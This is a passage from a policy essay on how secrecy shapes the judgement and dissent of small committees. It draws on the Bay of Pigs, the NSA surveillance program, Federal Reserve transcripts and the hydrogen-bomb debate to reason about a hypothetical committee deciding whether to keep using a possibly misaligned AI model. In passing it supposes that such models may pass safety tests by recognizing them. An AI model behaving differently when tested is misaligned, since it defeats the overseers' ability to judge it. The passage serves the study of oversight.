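The excluded people had much more to offer in the Bay of Pigs invasion. On April 17, 1961, about 1,500 Cuban exiles whom the CIA had trained and armed landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated and captured them within two days. In *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation*, the agency's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick (1961), used interviews with about 125 employees to examine how the CIA had planned the invasion.

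The planners first meant to build up guerrilla groups slowly inside Cuba. When that failed, they turned to a landing that would hold some ground and produce a "shock", which they hoped would win Cubans over. The plan depended on whether Cubans would rise up. A unit of four intelligence officers in the section preparing the landing both collected and interpreted the evidence on this question. Kirkpatrick thought officers so deeply involved in the preparations could not be expected to be altogether objective. He thought a senior analyst with no part in the project should have done the work.

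Several such people were available. The chief of the project's ordinary intelligence section was never allowed into its war room, "for security reasons", and had no clearance for photographic intelligence. The CIA's senior technical staffs had little say, and its Project Review Committee never looked at the plan. Robert Amory, who ran the agency's analytical side, was not officially told of the plan either. At the State Department, Roger Hilsman, the head of its intelligence bureau, heard enough to become worried and asked to have his experts study the chance of an uprising. According to Hilsman's memoir *To Move a Nation* (1967), Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused because so few people were supposed to know about the plan.

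These analysts had already written much of what the planners needed. Government intelligence reports from November 1960 and February 1961 put Castro's forces at an estimated 32,000 soldiers and 200,000 militiamen. Kirkpatrick found clear warning in the latest intelligence studies that the plan needed a calm reappraisal. He also found that the agency had no evidence of an organized resistance that could lead an uprising. Even so, the planners' figures for the opposition grew from about 1,200 guerrillas and 1,000 other people engaged in conspiracy and sabotage in their March 11 paper to nearly 7,000 "insurgents" by April 12. Kirkpatrick suspected that this term included people who merely disliked Castro.

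The Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved the plan and might have been another check on it. They later explained that their staff could not study the final version in the normal way because the planners had presented it only orally. Nineteen years later, the Joint Chiefs received the Iranian rescue plan in much the same way.

The secrecy did little to hide the operation. American newspapers had been reporting on the recruitment and training for more than three months, often with some accuracy. By April, 588 people worked in the CIA branch that ran the project, and the exile brigade had nearly 1,400 members. Excluding one intelligence chief from the discussions can't have done much to keep the secret from Castro. The agency also told far too much to some people who were in real danger of capture. One radio operator inside Cuba knew about almost every paramilitary operation there.

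Secrecy does not fully explain the failure. Kirkpatrick attributed the neglect of the senior staffs partly to the project chiefs' inexperience and poor management. The CIA's chief of operations for secret work received at least two explicit warnings that others were mismanaging the project, and chose not to get involved. Outside the CIA, an official named Mann opposed the plan in a memo to Rusk, according to an oral history published by ADST (2017), an association that interviews former diplomats. The operation went ahead even though at least one well-placed person was free to object.

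The December 1961 *Memorandum from CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick to CIA Director McCone* ranks the causes of the Bay of Pigs failure and does not include secrecy among them. Kirkpatrick blamed the government for underestimating the size of the task, failing to plan for every contingency and committing too few resources. Others disputed his account altogether. Richard Bissell, the head of the CIA's operations directorate, wrote a long reply, *An Analysis of the Cuban Operation*, which tried to separate the agency's responsibility from the rest of the government's. Much later, the CIA historian Pfeiffer (2016) attacked Kirkpatrick's findings in *Bay of Pigs Volume V*, a draft that the agency never finished and whose scholarship and tone it criticized.

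Secrecy made the planners' isolation easy to justify. Amory's and Hilsman's staffs existed to test claims like the belief in an uprising, and either could have tested it in days. They might not have persuaded President Kennedy, but he would at least have had an assessment from people who had not spent a year preparing the landing.

Kirkpatrick's survey was then kept secret itself. Only a few senior officers were allowed to read it, according to a historical article from the CIA. It stayed in the director's safe for 36 years, until a freedom of information request led to its release in 1998, according to Scout Archives' *The Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation and Associated Documents*. It was still secret when the Iranian rescue was planned, so the planners can't have learned much from it.

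### The lawyer who worked alone

A closed group's mistake can last for years if no event exposes it. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some communications into and out of the United States without court orders, and to carry out other activities that long remained secret. He renewed the authorization about every 45 days. Congress later ordered the inspectors general of the agencies involved to investigate. Their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) describes how few lawyers had examined the program.

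Bush personally decided each request to give access to anyone who was not needed to run the program. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the executive branch what the law allows, normally has colleagues check every opinion. From October 2001 to May 2003, only one of its lawyers, John Yoo, had access to the program. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, did not know that Yoo was working on it. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the first authorization on the day he learned of the program. He later asked for access for his deputy and his chief of staff, and the White House did not grant it.

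The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally required a court order for this kind of wiretapping inside the country. Yoo argued that the act did not restrict the President's power to protect national security. But the act also allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant it to apply in wartime. Yoo did not mention that provision. He also did not discuss the Supreme Court's leading case on the limits of presidential power, the 1952 decision that stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. He described some of the program's secret activities inaccurately.

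Any experienced national security lawyer could have found most of these faults, because they would have known the statute and the Supreme Court's decision, both of which were public. A reviewer would also have needed access to the classified program to see that Yoo had misdescribed it.

Yoo had worked alone for about nineteen months when he left in May 2003, and the White House chose Patrick Philbin to take over his role. By August, about three months later, Philbin had found serious problems and was raising concerns. Jack Goldsmith, who replaced Bybee as head of the office in October, soon shared his concerns, and so did James Comey, the new deputy attorney general, after he gained access early in 2004.

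On March 4, 2004, Ashcroft agreed with Comey about the legal problems. He went into hospital with acute pancreatitis the same day, which left Comey in charge of the department. Comey refused to certify part of the program. On the evening of March 10, the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the President's chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's room in intensive care to ask him to sign the renewal. According to Comey's later testimony, Ashcroft explained his legal objections and then told them that Comey was now the attorney general.

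Bush renewed the program the next morning without the Justice Department's certification, and Gonzales certified it instead. Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters. Goldsmith's notes list the "shoddiness" of the earlier legal review and the program's "over-secrecy" among his reasons. At about 1:30 a.m. on March 12, the FBI director, Robert Mueller, wrote by hand that he would have to resign if the President ordered the FBI to continue without further legal advice. Comey and Mueller both spoke to Bush later that day. Comey thought the President had not been fully informed of the department's concerns, although his staff had known about them for weeks. On March 17 Bush changed some of the activities and ended others that the department considered unlawful.

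The program's defenders could say that the country had just suffered a terrible attack and expected another, and that wider knowledge of the program might have led terrorists to change how they communicated. They could add that the NSA's inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse. The White House also kept other lawyers out and dealt directly with one whose broad view of presidential power suited it. If it had read in three more lawyers with the same view, they might well have approved the same conclusion.

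Goldsmith, a Bush appointee, and Philbin first tried to save the program with a better argument, based on Congress's resolution authorizing force after the attacks. By May 2004 they had written a 108-page opinion that used this argument to defend the interception of terrorist communications. If an ally had checked Yoo's draft in 2001, the administration could have had a stronger legal position and avoided the crisis. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the strict limits on access had undermined the department's ability to do its job, and called the reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate".

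This is the clearest of the four cases, because the White House excluded particular people, the inspectors could name what they would have checked, and others found the faults once they had access. Including them would probably have added little risk of a leak. After the first authorization, the NSA's director briefed 80 to 90 people in a conference room. If each of them had a 1 percent chance of leaking, as in the earlier calculation, one more lawyer would have raised the total risk by less than half a percentage point. The program eventually leaked to *The New York Times*, which revealed it in December 2005 and said it had spoken to nearly a dozen current and former officials.

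Nobody had scheduled a review of Yoo's opinions, and they got their first independent reading only because he left and the White House had to replace him. If he had stayed for the rest of Bush's first term, the same opinions might have supported the program until newspapers exposed it. The ten members of an AI committee could not count on a resignation to prompt a similar review in the few days they have.

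## What secrecy does to judgement and candour in the room

Secrecy affects whom committee members can consult, how they judge the papers in front of them, and how freely they argue about those papers. People tend to rate information more highly because it is secret, so the ten members may trust their file too much. But people also speak more frankly when they don't expect the public to read what they said, so the members may be more willing to question the file aloud.

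### The same paper with and without a stamp

In 1995 US officials disagreed about whether to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. According to the Lowy Institute, the State Department wrote a paper for intervening, and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, wrote one against. For *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), Travers, Van Boven and Judd gave both papers to volunteers. They told some that the State Department's paper had been secret and the other public, and told the rest the reverse. The volunteers tended to prefer whichever paper was labeled secret. The papers' contents can't explain this, because the researchers chose at random which version each volunteer heard.

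In *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013), secret information received an average quality rating of 7.46 on a scale from 1 to 11, and public information received 6.93. The gap is about a twentieth of the scale. It was statistically significant at the 5 percent level but not at the stricter 1 percent level, so this is reasonable evidence of a small effect.

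*The Secrecy Heuristic* covers two other experiments. In one, volunteers gave secret information more weight than public information when they made recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the other, they rated a National Security Council paper more highly if they thought it was secret, and they thought better of other people's decisions if these rested on secret information. A legislator who later reviewed the committee's vote might judge it more favourably for the same reason. The samples were probably small. Richey gives a correlation of 0.41 between the ratings of information and of decisions, with a p-value of 0.003, which a standard test would produce with about 50 people.

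Dick Heuer, presumably the former CIA officer who wrote a well-known book on analysts' biases, objected in a comment on Richey's post that nobody had shown this preference to be a mistake. If classified reports are usually more accurate than newspaper stories, it makes sense to trust them more. Another commenter, Kristan Wheaton, replied that people in the experiments preferred the secret version even when the text was identical. Both points seem right. A label can be a useful clue for someone who knows nothing else, but a reader who has the whole paper can judge its reasoning directly. The label also becomes a weaker clue as officials classify more freely.

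Nearly every paper the ten-member committee read would be classified, so the label could make internal reports look better than outside work but not better than each other. Suppose a classified test report puts the chance that the model is misaligned at 10 percent, and a published study of similar models implies 50 percent. A member who trusted the two equally might settle on 30 percent. If she weighted them by the average ratings from the jets experiment, she would settle on 29.3 percent, a difference that would hardly ever change a vote. The bias would do real harm only if it were much stronger in people who handle secrets every day than in volunteers who read two papers once.

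Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiments or repeated them with officials who hold clearances. Later studies have tested related questions. Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* uses three survey experiments to test whether Americans mind when their government hides its part in a foreign conflict. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two surveys to argue that hints from unnamed officials can raise support for military force, because people infer that the operation is succeeding. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) came closest to a test on professionals when they asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people to rate information that carried different grades for reliability and credibility. But readers are supposed to take those grades into account because they describe how good the information is, whereas a secrecy marking describes only the harm that disclosure would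 do.

### What Ellsberg told Kissinger

Daniel Ellsberg believed that secrets had a much stronger effect on people who read them every day. In 1968 he was a respected Vietnam War analyst who had worked at the Pentagon and at RAND, a research institute. Henry Kissinger, a Harvard professor, was about to become Richard Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger had often read Top Secret papers as a consultant, but Ellsberg told him to expect perhaps fifteen or twenty special clearances above that level, according to an extract from Ellsberg's memoir *Secrets* on Phawker, a culture website.

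*Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (Mother Jones, 2010) quotes Ellsberg's prediction of how Kissinger would react to gaining access to secret information. For about two weeks he would feel like a fool for having written and advised without it. Then he would get used to having it and start to think everyone without it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to notice how often the secret reports were wrong and how much they left out. By then it would be "very hard for you to learn from anybody who doesn't have these clearances". When such people advised him, he would wonder whether they would say the same if they knew what he knew. He would also have to hide what he knew, and would end up managing their impressions instead of listening.

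Ellsberg's account is testimony about his own experience and that of people he knew, and he published it more than thirty years after the conversation. By then he had leaked the Pentagon Papers and become one of the best-known opponents of government secrecy. Still, he had held such clearances himself, and the mechanism he described differs from the one in the experiments. A reader who overrates a secret paper by half a point still reads the public one, but an official who has stopped listening to outsiders gives the public study no weight, so in the example above her estimate would stay at 10 percent.

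A letter from July 1971 suggests that Kissinger had not stopped listening to all outsiders. Newspapers had begun printing the Pentagon Papers the month before, and the White House was reportedly planning to cut back on clearances. Bator (1971), a Harvard economist who had served in Lyndon Johnson's White House, warned Kissinger that using clearances to cut off the government's outside advisers could do the country great harm. He wrote that nobody understood better than Kissinger why the right outsiders had to be available at short notice. That may have been flattery. The outsiders he named, such as the economist Thomas Schelling, were also people whose clearances he wanted kept up to date, whereas Ellsberg's warning was about people without clearances.

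### The transcripts that nobody knew about

The argument that privacy makes people franker has better data behind it. One version, published in the online national security magazine War on the Rocks, is that advisers find it easier to tell powerful people the truth in private. Researchers can rarely test this, because they would need a record of what people said when they believed no record would be kept. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, accidentally produced such a record.

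The Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee, which has 19 members, 12 of them voting at a time, meets eight times a year to set interest rates. The staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and had filed transcripts of almost everything said. Members believed that the staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes, and most learned of the transcripts only in October 1993, when Representative Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and members could expect it to do the same with new ones.

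Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, had told Congress that members needed to be able to try out half-formed ideas, and that publishing their discussions would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

The transcripts showed that members had disagreed far more often than their votes suggested. Meade (2005) found that they voiced disagreement with the proposed interest rate about 30 percent of the time but voted against it less than 10 percent of the time. She points to a similar gap at the Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices dissented in 40 percent of private conference votes and 9 percent of official decisions.

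Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the 1993 discovery to test whether publicity discourages disagreement. Their model assumes that members want outsiders to think they are competent. A member who speaks against the chair and turns out to be wrong looks bad on her own, but if she goes along with a mistake, everyone shares the blame. Publishing the discussion therefore makes dissent riskier. Using the transcripts, they recorded whether each member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposals before and after the discovery, and found that members did so less often afterward. Their earlier working paper (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) had found this both for the interest rate and for the committee's "bias", its indication of which way rates might move next.

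A comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of publicity from the effects of other changes around the same time. In February 1994, for instance, the Fed began announcing its rate changes immediately. The economy was also recovering, which may have left less to argue about.

### Fewer questions and better homework

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tried to deal with this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* by using software that sorts words into topics and estimates how much time each speaker spent on each one. They analysed the transcripts of all 149 meetings under Greenspan, but their main comparison covers 1989 to 1997 and the 19 members who were serving when the transcripts came to light. They looked separately at two parts of each meeting. In the first, members gave their views on the economy, usually from prepared remarks. In the second, Greenspan said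 what he wanted to do about interest rates and the others responded.

They then compared newcomers with veterans who had spent 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system. A newcomer has more of a reputation still to make, so publicity should affect her more. Changes in the economy should affect both groups in much the same way, so they largely cancel out of the comparison. These were the changes in the second part of the meeting, as percentages of the average before November 1993:

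| Per member and meeting | All members | Newcomers compared with veterans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words | +30% | no clear difference |
| Statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +45% | +78% |

Members made fewer, longer statements and asked fewer questions, and newcomers cut back on both more than veterans did. Part of the overall drop may come from the Fed's editors, who began tidying the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interruptions. But editing would explain the difference between newcomers and veterans only if the editors had treated the two groups differently. Hansen and colleagues also ran the same test on an imaginary change in October 1990 and found almost no effect.

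The evidence on disagreement itself is weaker. The software estimated that newcomers became about 3.5 percent more likely than veterans to go along with Greenspan, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used more topics. There was also no significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used Meade and Stasavage's own record of who had disagreed.

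Publicity also had a benefit that Greenspan had not mentioned. In the discussion of the economy, newcomers cited 48 percent more numbers relative to veterans and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests that they prepared more. Their colleagues also seemed to pay more attention to them. The topics newcomers raised at one meeting became a better predictor of what Greenspan discussed at the next, by 2 to 12 percent depending on the measure. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was probably at least as large as the loss from conformity. They don't claim that this led to better interest rates, and a newcomer could raise a topic that Greenspan later discussed and still be wrong about it.

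In 2015 the Bank of England adopted a rule that may capture some of the benefits of both privacy and publication. Its rate-setters spend one day in open debate and another reading prepared statements explaining their positions. The Bank agreed to keep the first day private and to publish transcripts of the second after eight years. The rule followed a review by Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor. In *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, Hays reports that Meade now expects Warsh to seek more open debate at the Fed too.

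### A private discussion of a public question

The Fed studies support keeping a committee's discussion private for a time. They offer very little evidence about keeping its subject secret, because the subject was public before and after 1993. The public knew that the committee set interest rates and roughly when it met. The main figures for prices and jobs were also public, so an outside economist could work out what she would do in the committee's place and publish her answer, which members could read before they voted.

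The Fed kept its staff's forecasts confidential for years, and before 1994 traders had to infer a rate change from its actions in the markets. But they usually did so quickly, and the Fed published each member's vote and the dissenters' reasons a few weeks later. In Pozen's terms this was a very shallow secret. Outsiders didn't know who had said what, but they could criticise the committee's decisions, and often did.

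If the Fed had hidden that it was setting rates, its members might have spoken just as freely, but nobody outside would have known to send them criticism. The 1993 change offers no evidence about how much harm that would have done. There's also no reason to think that hiding the topic would have made the discussion franker, because a member who is afraid of looking foolish only needs to know that nobody will publish her remarks, even if the public knows what is being discussed.

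### Closed minutes for the ten members

Closed minutes could still help the ten-member committee. Each Fed member asked about 1.4 questions in the policy discussion before 1993, and about one afterward, when members expected the transcripts to become public. Ten people who behaved the same way would ask about 14 questions in private and ten with a public transcript. The four missing questions might well be the basic ones, such as an official asking how anyone knows the model didn't recognize the test. The company's chief executive might also find it easier to admit doubts about the model if investors would never read them.

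Secrecy would remove some of the committee's incentive to prepare, though members would have less time to prepare anyway with only a few days before the vote. It might also encourage unhelpful candor, since a member could argue more openly that the model should keep running because it makes money.

Closed minutes protect members from the public but not from one another. The Fed's members already held back when they thought the tapes were gone. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said in a book published in 1987 that a young president with a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors". Members who disagree with the chair may also see little point in voting against him or her, since University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the final decision has followed the chair's preference much more closely than anyone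 else's. On the AI committee, a company leader who annoyed the officials could put a contract or a clearance at risk, and those officials would be in the room even if the minutes stayed secret. Privacy by itself would also not get members to mention facts that only they know, since the students in the hidden-profile experiments failed to do so in private.

Hiding the question from all outsiders would hurt the committee much more. The members would probably trust their file a little too much and, if Ellsberg was right, would increasingly discount anyone who hadn't read it. The best correction would be a specific objection from someone who had studied the same problem elsewhere, such as a researcher who had found that models like this one often pass the company's test by recognizing it. She could make that objection without seeing the memo, but she would have to know that somebody was relying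 on the test. Frank discussion among the ten members can't replace her objection if none of them has heard of her result.

The government might reply that a rival could learn from the announced question that something was wrong with the model. The Fed avoids a similar problem by meeting on dates published well in advance and asking the same question each time, so a meeting is not in itself a sign of trouble. The AI committee could likewise announce that it reviews every month whether the company's best model is safe to keep using, and invite comments on how to judge that. An emergency meeting between those dates could stay secret, and the members would already have the researcher's letter when the memo arrived.

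## What a member who disagrees can do

If nine of the ten members vote to keep using the model and one votes to stop, the dissenter can keep arguing, put her objection in writing, take it to someone more senior, report it to an inspector general or a legislator, resign, or tell the public. The researcher who wrote the memo has mostly the same choices but less standing.

A member who disagrees can argue in the meeting without breaking any secrecy rule, as long as everyone present has access to whatever she cites. Only the other members learn that she disagrees, and she mostly risks losing their goodwill. She can also lawfully write a dissent, but if it draws on a classified memo, it carries the memo's marking. She can't keep a copy at home, and other officials decide who reads it. The dissent does leave a dated record, which an investigator could find years later and her opponents could use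 against her. For the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, such a record proved both useful and harmful.

### Eight advisers against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Edward Teller and others called for a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start one. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, whose other members were the physicists Enrico Fermi, Isidor Rabi and Lee DuBridge, the chemists James Conant and Glenn Seaborg, the metallurgist Cyril Smith, and two men from industry, Hartley Rowe and Oliver Buckley. Seaborg was in Europe and missed the meeting, but he had written to Oppenheimer that he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

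The other eight met in Washington in late October. In its secret report of October 30, the General Advisory Committee (1949) told the Commission that no member would endorse a high-priority program, although the eight believed a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They disagreed only about how firmly the United States should renounce it.

Conant, Rowe, Smith, DuBridge, Buckley and Oppenheimer signed the majority annex. They wrote that the super bomb's power had no inherent limit, that using it would mean slaughtering civilians, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. They wanted an unconditional commitment not to build it, writing, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced."

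Fermi and Rabi signed the minority annex. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied American restraint to a pledge by other countries. They thought the United States could probably detect a foreign test, so the pledge might work even without inspectors.

All eight members asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement. The statement could name the hydrogen bomb's main fuel, deuterium, and describe the scale of the destruction, but leave out how to ignite the bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), the fullest history of the dispute, reports that Conant had raised the issue at the start of the meeting. Oppenheimer later recalled Conant saying that churches and other groups would probably approve of a firm stand. Those groups could hardly do so while the question was secret.

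### From the report to Truman's decision

The dissent reached President Truman through the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who on November 9 sent him the *Memorandum for the President by the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Lilienthal, 1949) with the advisers' views attached. Three of the five commissioners recommended against developing the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly first and go ahead if that failed. All five told Truman that public discussion was unavoidable and desirable, and that a general discussion would give away no secrets because the basic physics was well known.

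Supporters of the bomb pressed their case just as hard. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised on November 23 that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have it. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, asked Truman how one big explosion could be less moral than many smaller ones that killed as many people. Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence lobbied McMahon and Strauss. Rabi thought this broke the rules and regretted that he and his colleagues had gone home after their meeting. But everyone involved had access to the secret, and Oppenheimer was lobbying too. He met Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who was not convinced and reportedly asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example". Oppenheimer then gave up his plan to appeal directly to Truman.

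On November 18 *The Washington Post* reported that the government was considering the bomb, after a senator accidentally mentioned it on television. In response, Truman forbade government employees and scientific advisers to discuss it in public. More details reached the newspapers in January, and a public debate began without those employees and advisers. Harold Urey, the chemist who had discovered deuterium and was not a government adviser, warned that the Soviets would probably demand surrender if they alone had the weapon.

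In January 1950, newspaper readers could weigh Urey's warning, but only officials could read DuBridge's answer. He had calculated that about thirty atomic bombs could do the work of one Super against any realistic target, and that one Super would use enough material to make about eight of them. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper for the same area of destruction.

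Truman had asked Acheson, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense, Louis Johnson, to advise him. They met twice, and on January 31, 1950, all three recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly. They presented the recommendation to Truman that day in a seven-minute meeting. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), he said he had directed the Commission to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. He privately told Lilienthal to release no further official information about the project without his approval.

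Lilienthal brought the news to the advisers that afternoon. He wrote in his diary that the meeting was "like a funeral party", especially after he told them they were "all gagged". Some asked whether they should resign, and he urged them to stay.

### Heard and outweighed

Arguably, the system worked. Eight experts gave blunt advice, a majority of the commissioners agreed with them, and the President had nearly three months to consider their views. The Joint Chiefs wrote a detailed reply to the advisers' military arguments, and Truman said the reply made a lot of sense. He had to weigh the advisers' arguments against a hostile Congress, his military commanders and the risk of falling behind Stalin. Elected leaders are entitled to reject scientific advice, particularly when so much of it is about morality and diplomacy.

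The advice also had weaknesses unrelated to secrecy. Galison and Bernstein point out that the advisers had supported slower work on the Super since 1947 and didn't explain why they now wanted none. The majority hoped that restraint would set an example, but Soviet physicists were already studying hydrogen weapons and tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953. An American promise to hold back might not have affected the Soviet program.

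Robert Bacher, a former commissioner, suggested that an open debate might have changed the decision. Polls from the time only partly support this. Around the day of the announcement, 73 percent of Americans approved of making the bomb and 18 percent did not, so the majority annex would probably have lost a public vote. But when pollsters asked whether to seek an agreement with the Soviets first, 45 percent wanted to try and 48 percent wanted to build the bomb without waiting. By March, 68 percent wanted to try for an agreement first and 23 percent did not. Fermi and Rabi had proposed something fairly close to this. If the public had heard their argument in November, Truman might have had a political reason to offer the Soviets an agreement before committing himself, though most people doubted that one was possible.

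The advisers could therefore dissent forcefully but had no way to build support outside the government. Truman could estimate the political gain from approving the bomb because senators were demanding it in the newspapers, but he knew much less about who would have supported a refusal.

The written record later hurt Oppenheimer. At his 1954 security hearing, the government's lawyer quoted the majority annex to him, including its statement that the bomb should never be produced, and asked whether he had opposed only a crash program. "No. It opposed the program," he replied, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. The committee had asked him to sign as part of his job, and nothing in the classification rules stopped the government from using a secret dissent as evidence against its author.

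### Three thousand burned magazines

Truman's announcement freed scientists to argue about the hydrogen bomb in general terms, but the Commission still tried to limit what they said. In March 1950 it told its employees and consultants not to discuss even the unclassified technical aspects. According to Physics Today's *H‐Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950), it soon withdrew that wording because people might take any statement by its scientists as official confirmation, but the order itself apparently remained.

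Hans Bethe had declined to join Teller's project and wrote an article against the bomb for the April issue of *Scientific American*. He had sent a draft to colleagues, and the Commission saw it through them. Officials telegraphed the magazine to stop publication after part of the issue had already been printed. As *Scientific American* later recounted, the publisher, Gerard Piel, asked what was objectionable, and the officials replied that naming any details could compromise security. They eventually allowed publication with cuts. Government officers oversaw the burning of 3,000 printed copies and the melting of the original type.

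The cuts came to four technical paragraphs, according to MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish*, and Piel said they included information others had already published. Bethe's moral and political case survived in *Scientific American* and in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which ran *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, 1950) the same month. The Commission had a plausible reason for caution, because a sentence that is harmless from a journalist may tell a foreign physicist more if it comes from Bethe, who knew which ideas had failed. But the cuts left a scientist with access to secrets less free to repeat a published fact than one without it.

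Piel feared that someone at the Commission would accuse his small magazine of leaking secrets. He called *The New York Times*, which put the burning on its front page. The publicity protected him, and it probably drew more readers to the article than the four paragraphs would have.

### Taking it to a superior

A committee member who disagrees may write to the President or an agency head, using approved channels for classified papers. The usual difficulty is getting the recipient to read the letter. Two groups of Manhattan Project scientists tried to reach senior officials in 1945. In June, seven scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, proposed demonstrating the atomic bomb on uninhabited land before using it on a Japanese city. Franck took their report to Washington but could not see the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. Gordon Arneson, an aide to Stimson's advisory committee,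 recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the report had at least raised the question of the bomb's use, but the committee still favored using it directly against Japan at the first opportunity.

In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb unless Japan had seen the terms of surrender and refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels. General Groves's office held it until August 1, when Truman was still at the Potsdam conference in Germany, and he apparently never saw it. After the war the army told Szilard that the petition was secret and that he could not publish it. Because the signers had followed the secrecy rules, the people they were trying to overrule controlled when the petition arrived.

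Bypassing a manager to raise a concern can also be risky when no classified information is involved. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo at OpenAI about weak protection against foreign espionage and shared it with the board after a security incident. In his account, summarized in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the personnel department gave him a warning for sharing it. He says the company later fired him for leaking and told him the memo was why it fired him rather than warning him again. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

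### Inspectors general and legislators

A cleared employee of an intelligence agency, or of one of its contractors, can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who investigates government waste and wrongdoing. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 and related laws, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. The procedure may therefore take 21 days even when everyone follows it, but the oversight committee has to decide about the model within days.

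A member's report stays within a small group of people with security clearances. An inspector general is more independent than a manager, but a president can dismiss one, and Trump dismissed about seventeen in January 2025.

The committee member's objection probably would not qualify as an urgent concern. An urgent concern can be a serious problem or violation of law in an intelligence activity, a lie to Congress, or a reprisal against someone who reported one of these. The law expressly excludes differences of opinion about public policy. She would have a good case if she said that a manager had altered the test results, but if she said that the committee had read accurate results and taken too great a risk, a lawyer could easily call that a policy disagreement. The advisers of 1949 would almost certainly not have qualified, since the annexes alleged no misconduct.

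The word "intelligence" is another obstacle. In August 2019 a CIA officer filed a complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine's president, and the intelligence inspector general found it urgent and credible. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld the complaint from Congress after the Justice Department advised that the call was not an intelligence activity. Congress received it about six weeks after the officer filed it, and only because the inspector general had told the committees that it existed. Officials could also argue that a civilian department's use of an AI model is not an intelligence activity.

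Employees of Defense Department contractors can also go to the department's inspector general or a member of Congress to report a substantial and specific danger to public safety connected with their contract, and the law forbids their employer to retaliate. A misaligned model fits the description of such a danger better than it fits the definition of an urgent concern. But the law does not cover reports about contract work for intelligence agencies, which include the NSA, and it does not permit anyone to show classified papers to people who aren't authorized to see them.

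Other rules forbid agencies from demoting a person or revoking her clearance because she made a lawful complaint. If an agency does so anyway, she can appeal to inspectors general, but the agency head makes the final decision. Under *Egan*, she can't count on a court to restore her clearance.

### Resigning without giving the reason

She can legally resign, but she would still be bound by her secrecy agreement. She may announce that she has left, and perhaps that she disagreed, but she may not disclose what the memo contains. If the program is unacknowledged, she may not be able to name the job she left. She also loses her vote and her access to new evidence, so the other nine members will hear fewer objections.

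Cyrus Vance, Jimmy Carter's Secretary of State, opposed the attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran. On April 21, 1980, three days before the mission, he gave Carter his resignation and said he would leave whether or not it succeeded. He kept this private until the mission was over. If he had announced it earlier, people might have asked why, and the answer could have gotten people killed. The public learned of his objection only after eight men had died and it was too late to act on it.

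A threat to resign can be more effective, as when several senior officials were ready to leave over the surveillance program in 2004. It works if the person is hard to replace and leaving would prompt awkward questions. A company's chief executive could make such a threat, but a researcher unknown outside the company probably couldn't.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign departure papers that would have forbidden him to criticize the company, although he understood that he would lose his vested equity if he did not sign within 60 days. OpenAI promised to change the policy after the press reported on it. Kokotajlo could remain free to speak if he was willing to lose his equity. Someone bound by a government secrecy agreement doesn't have that choice, because the obligation lasts after they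 have given up the job and the money.

### Going public

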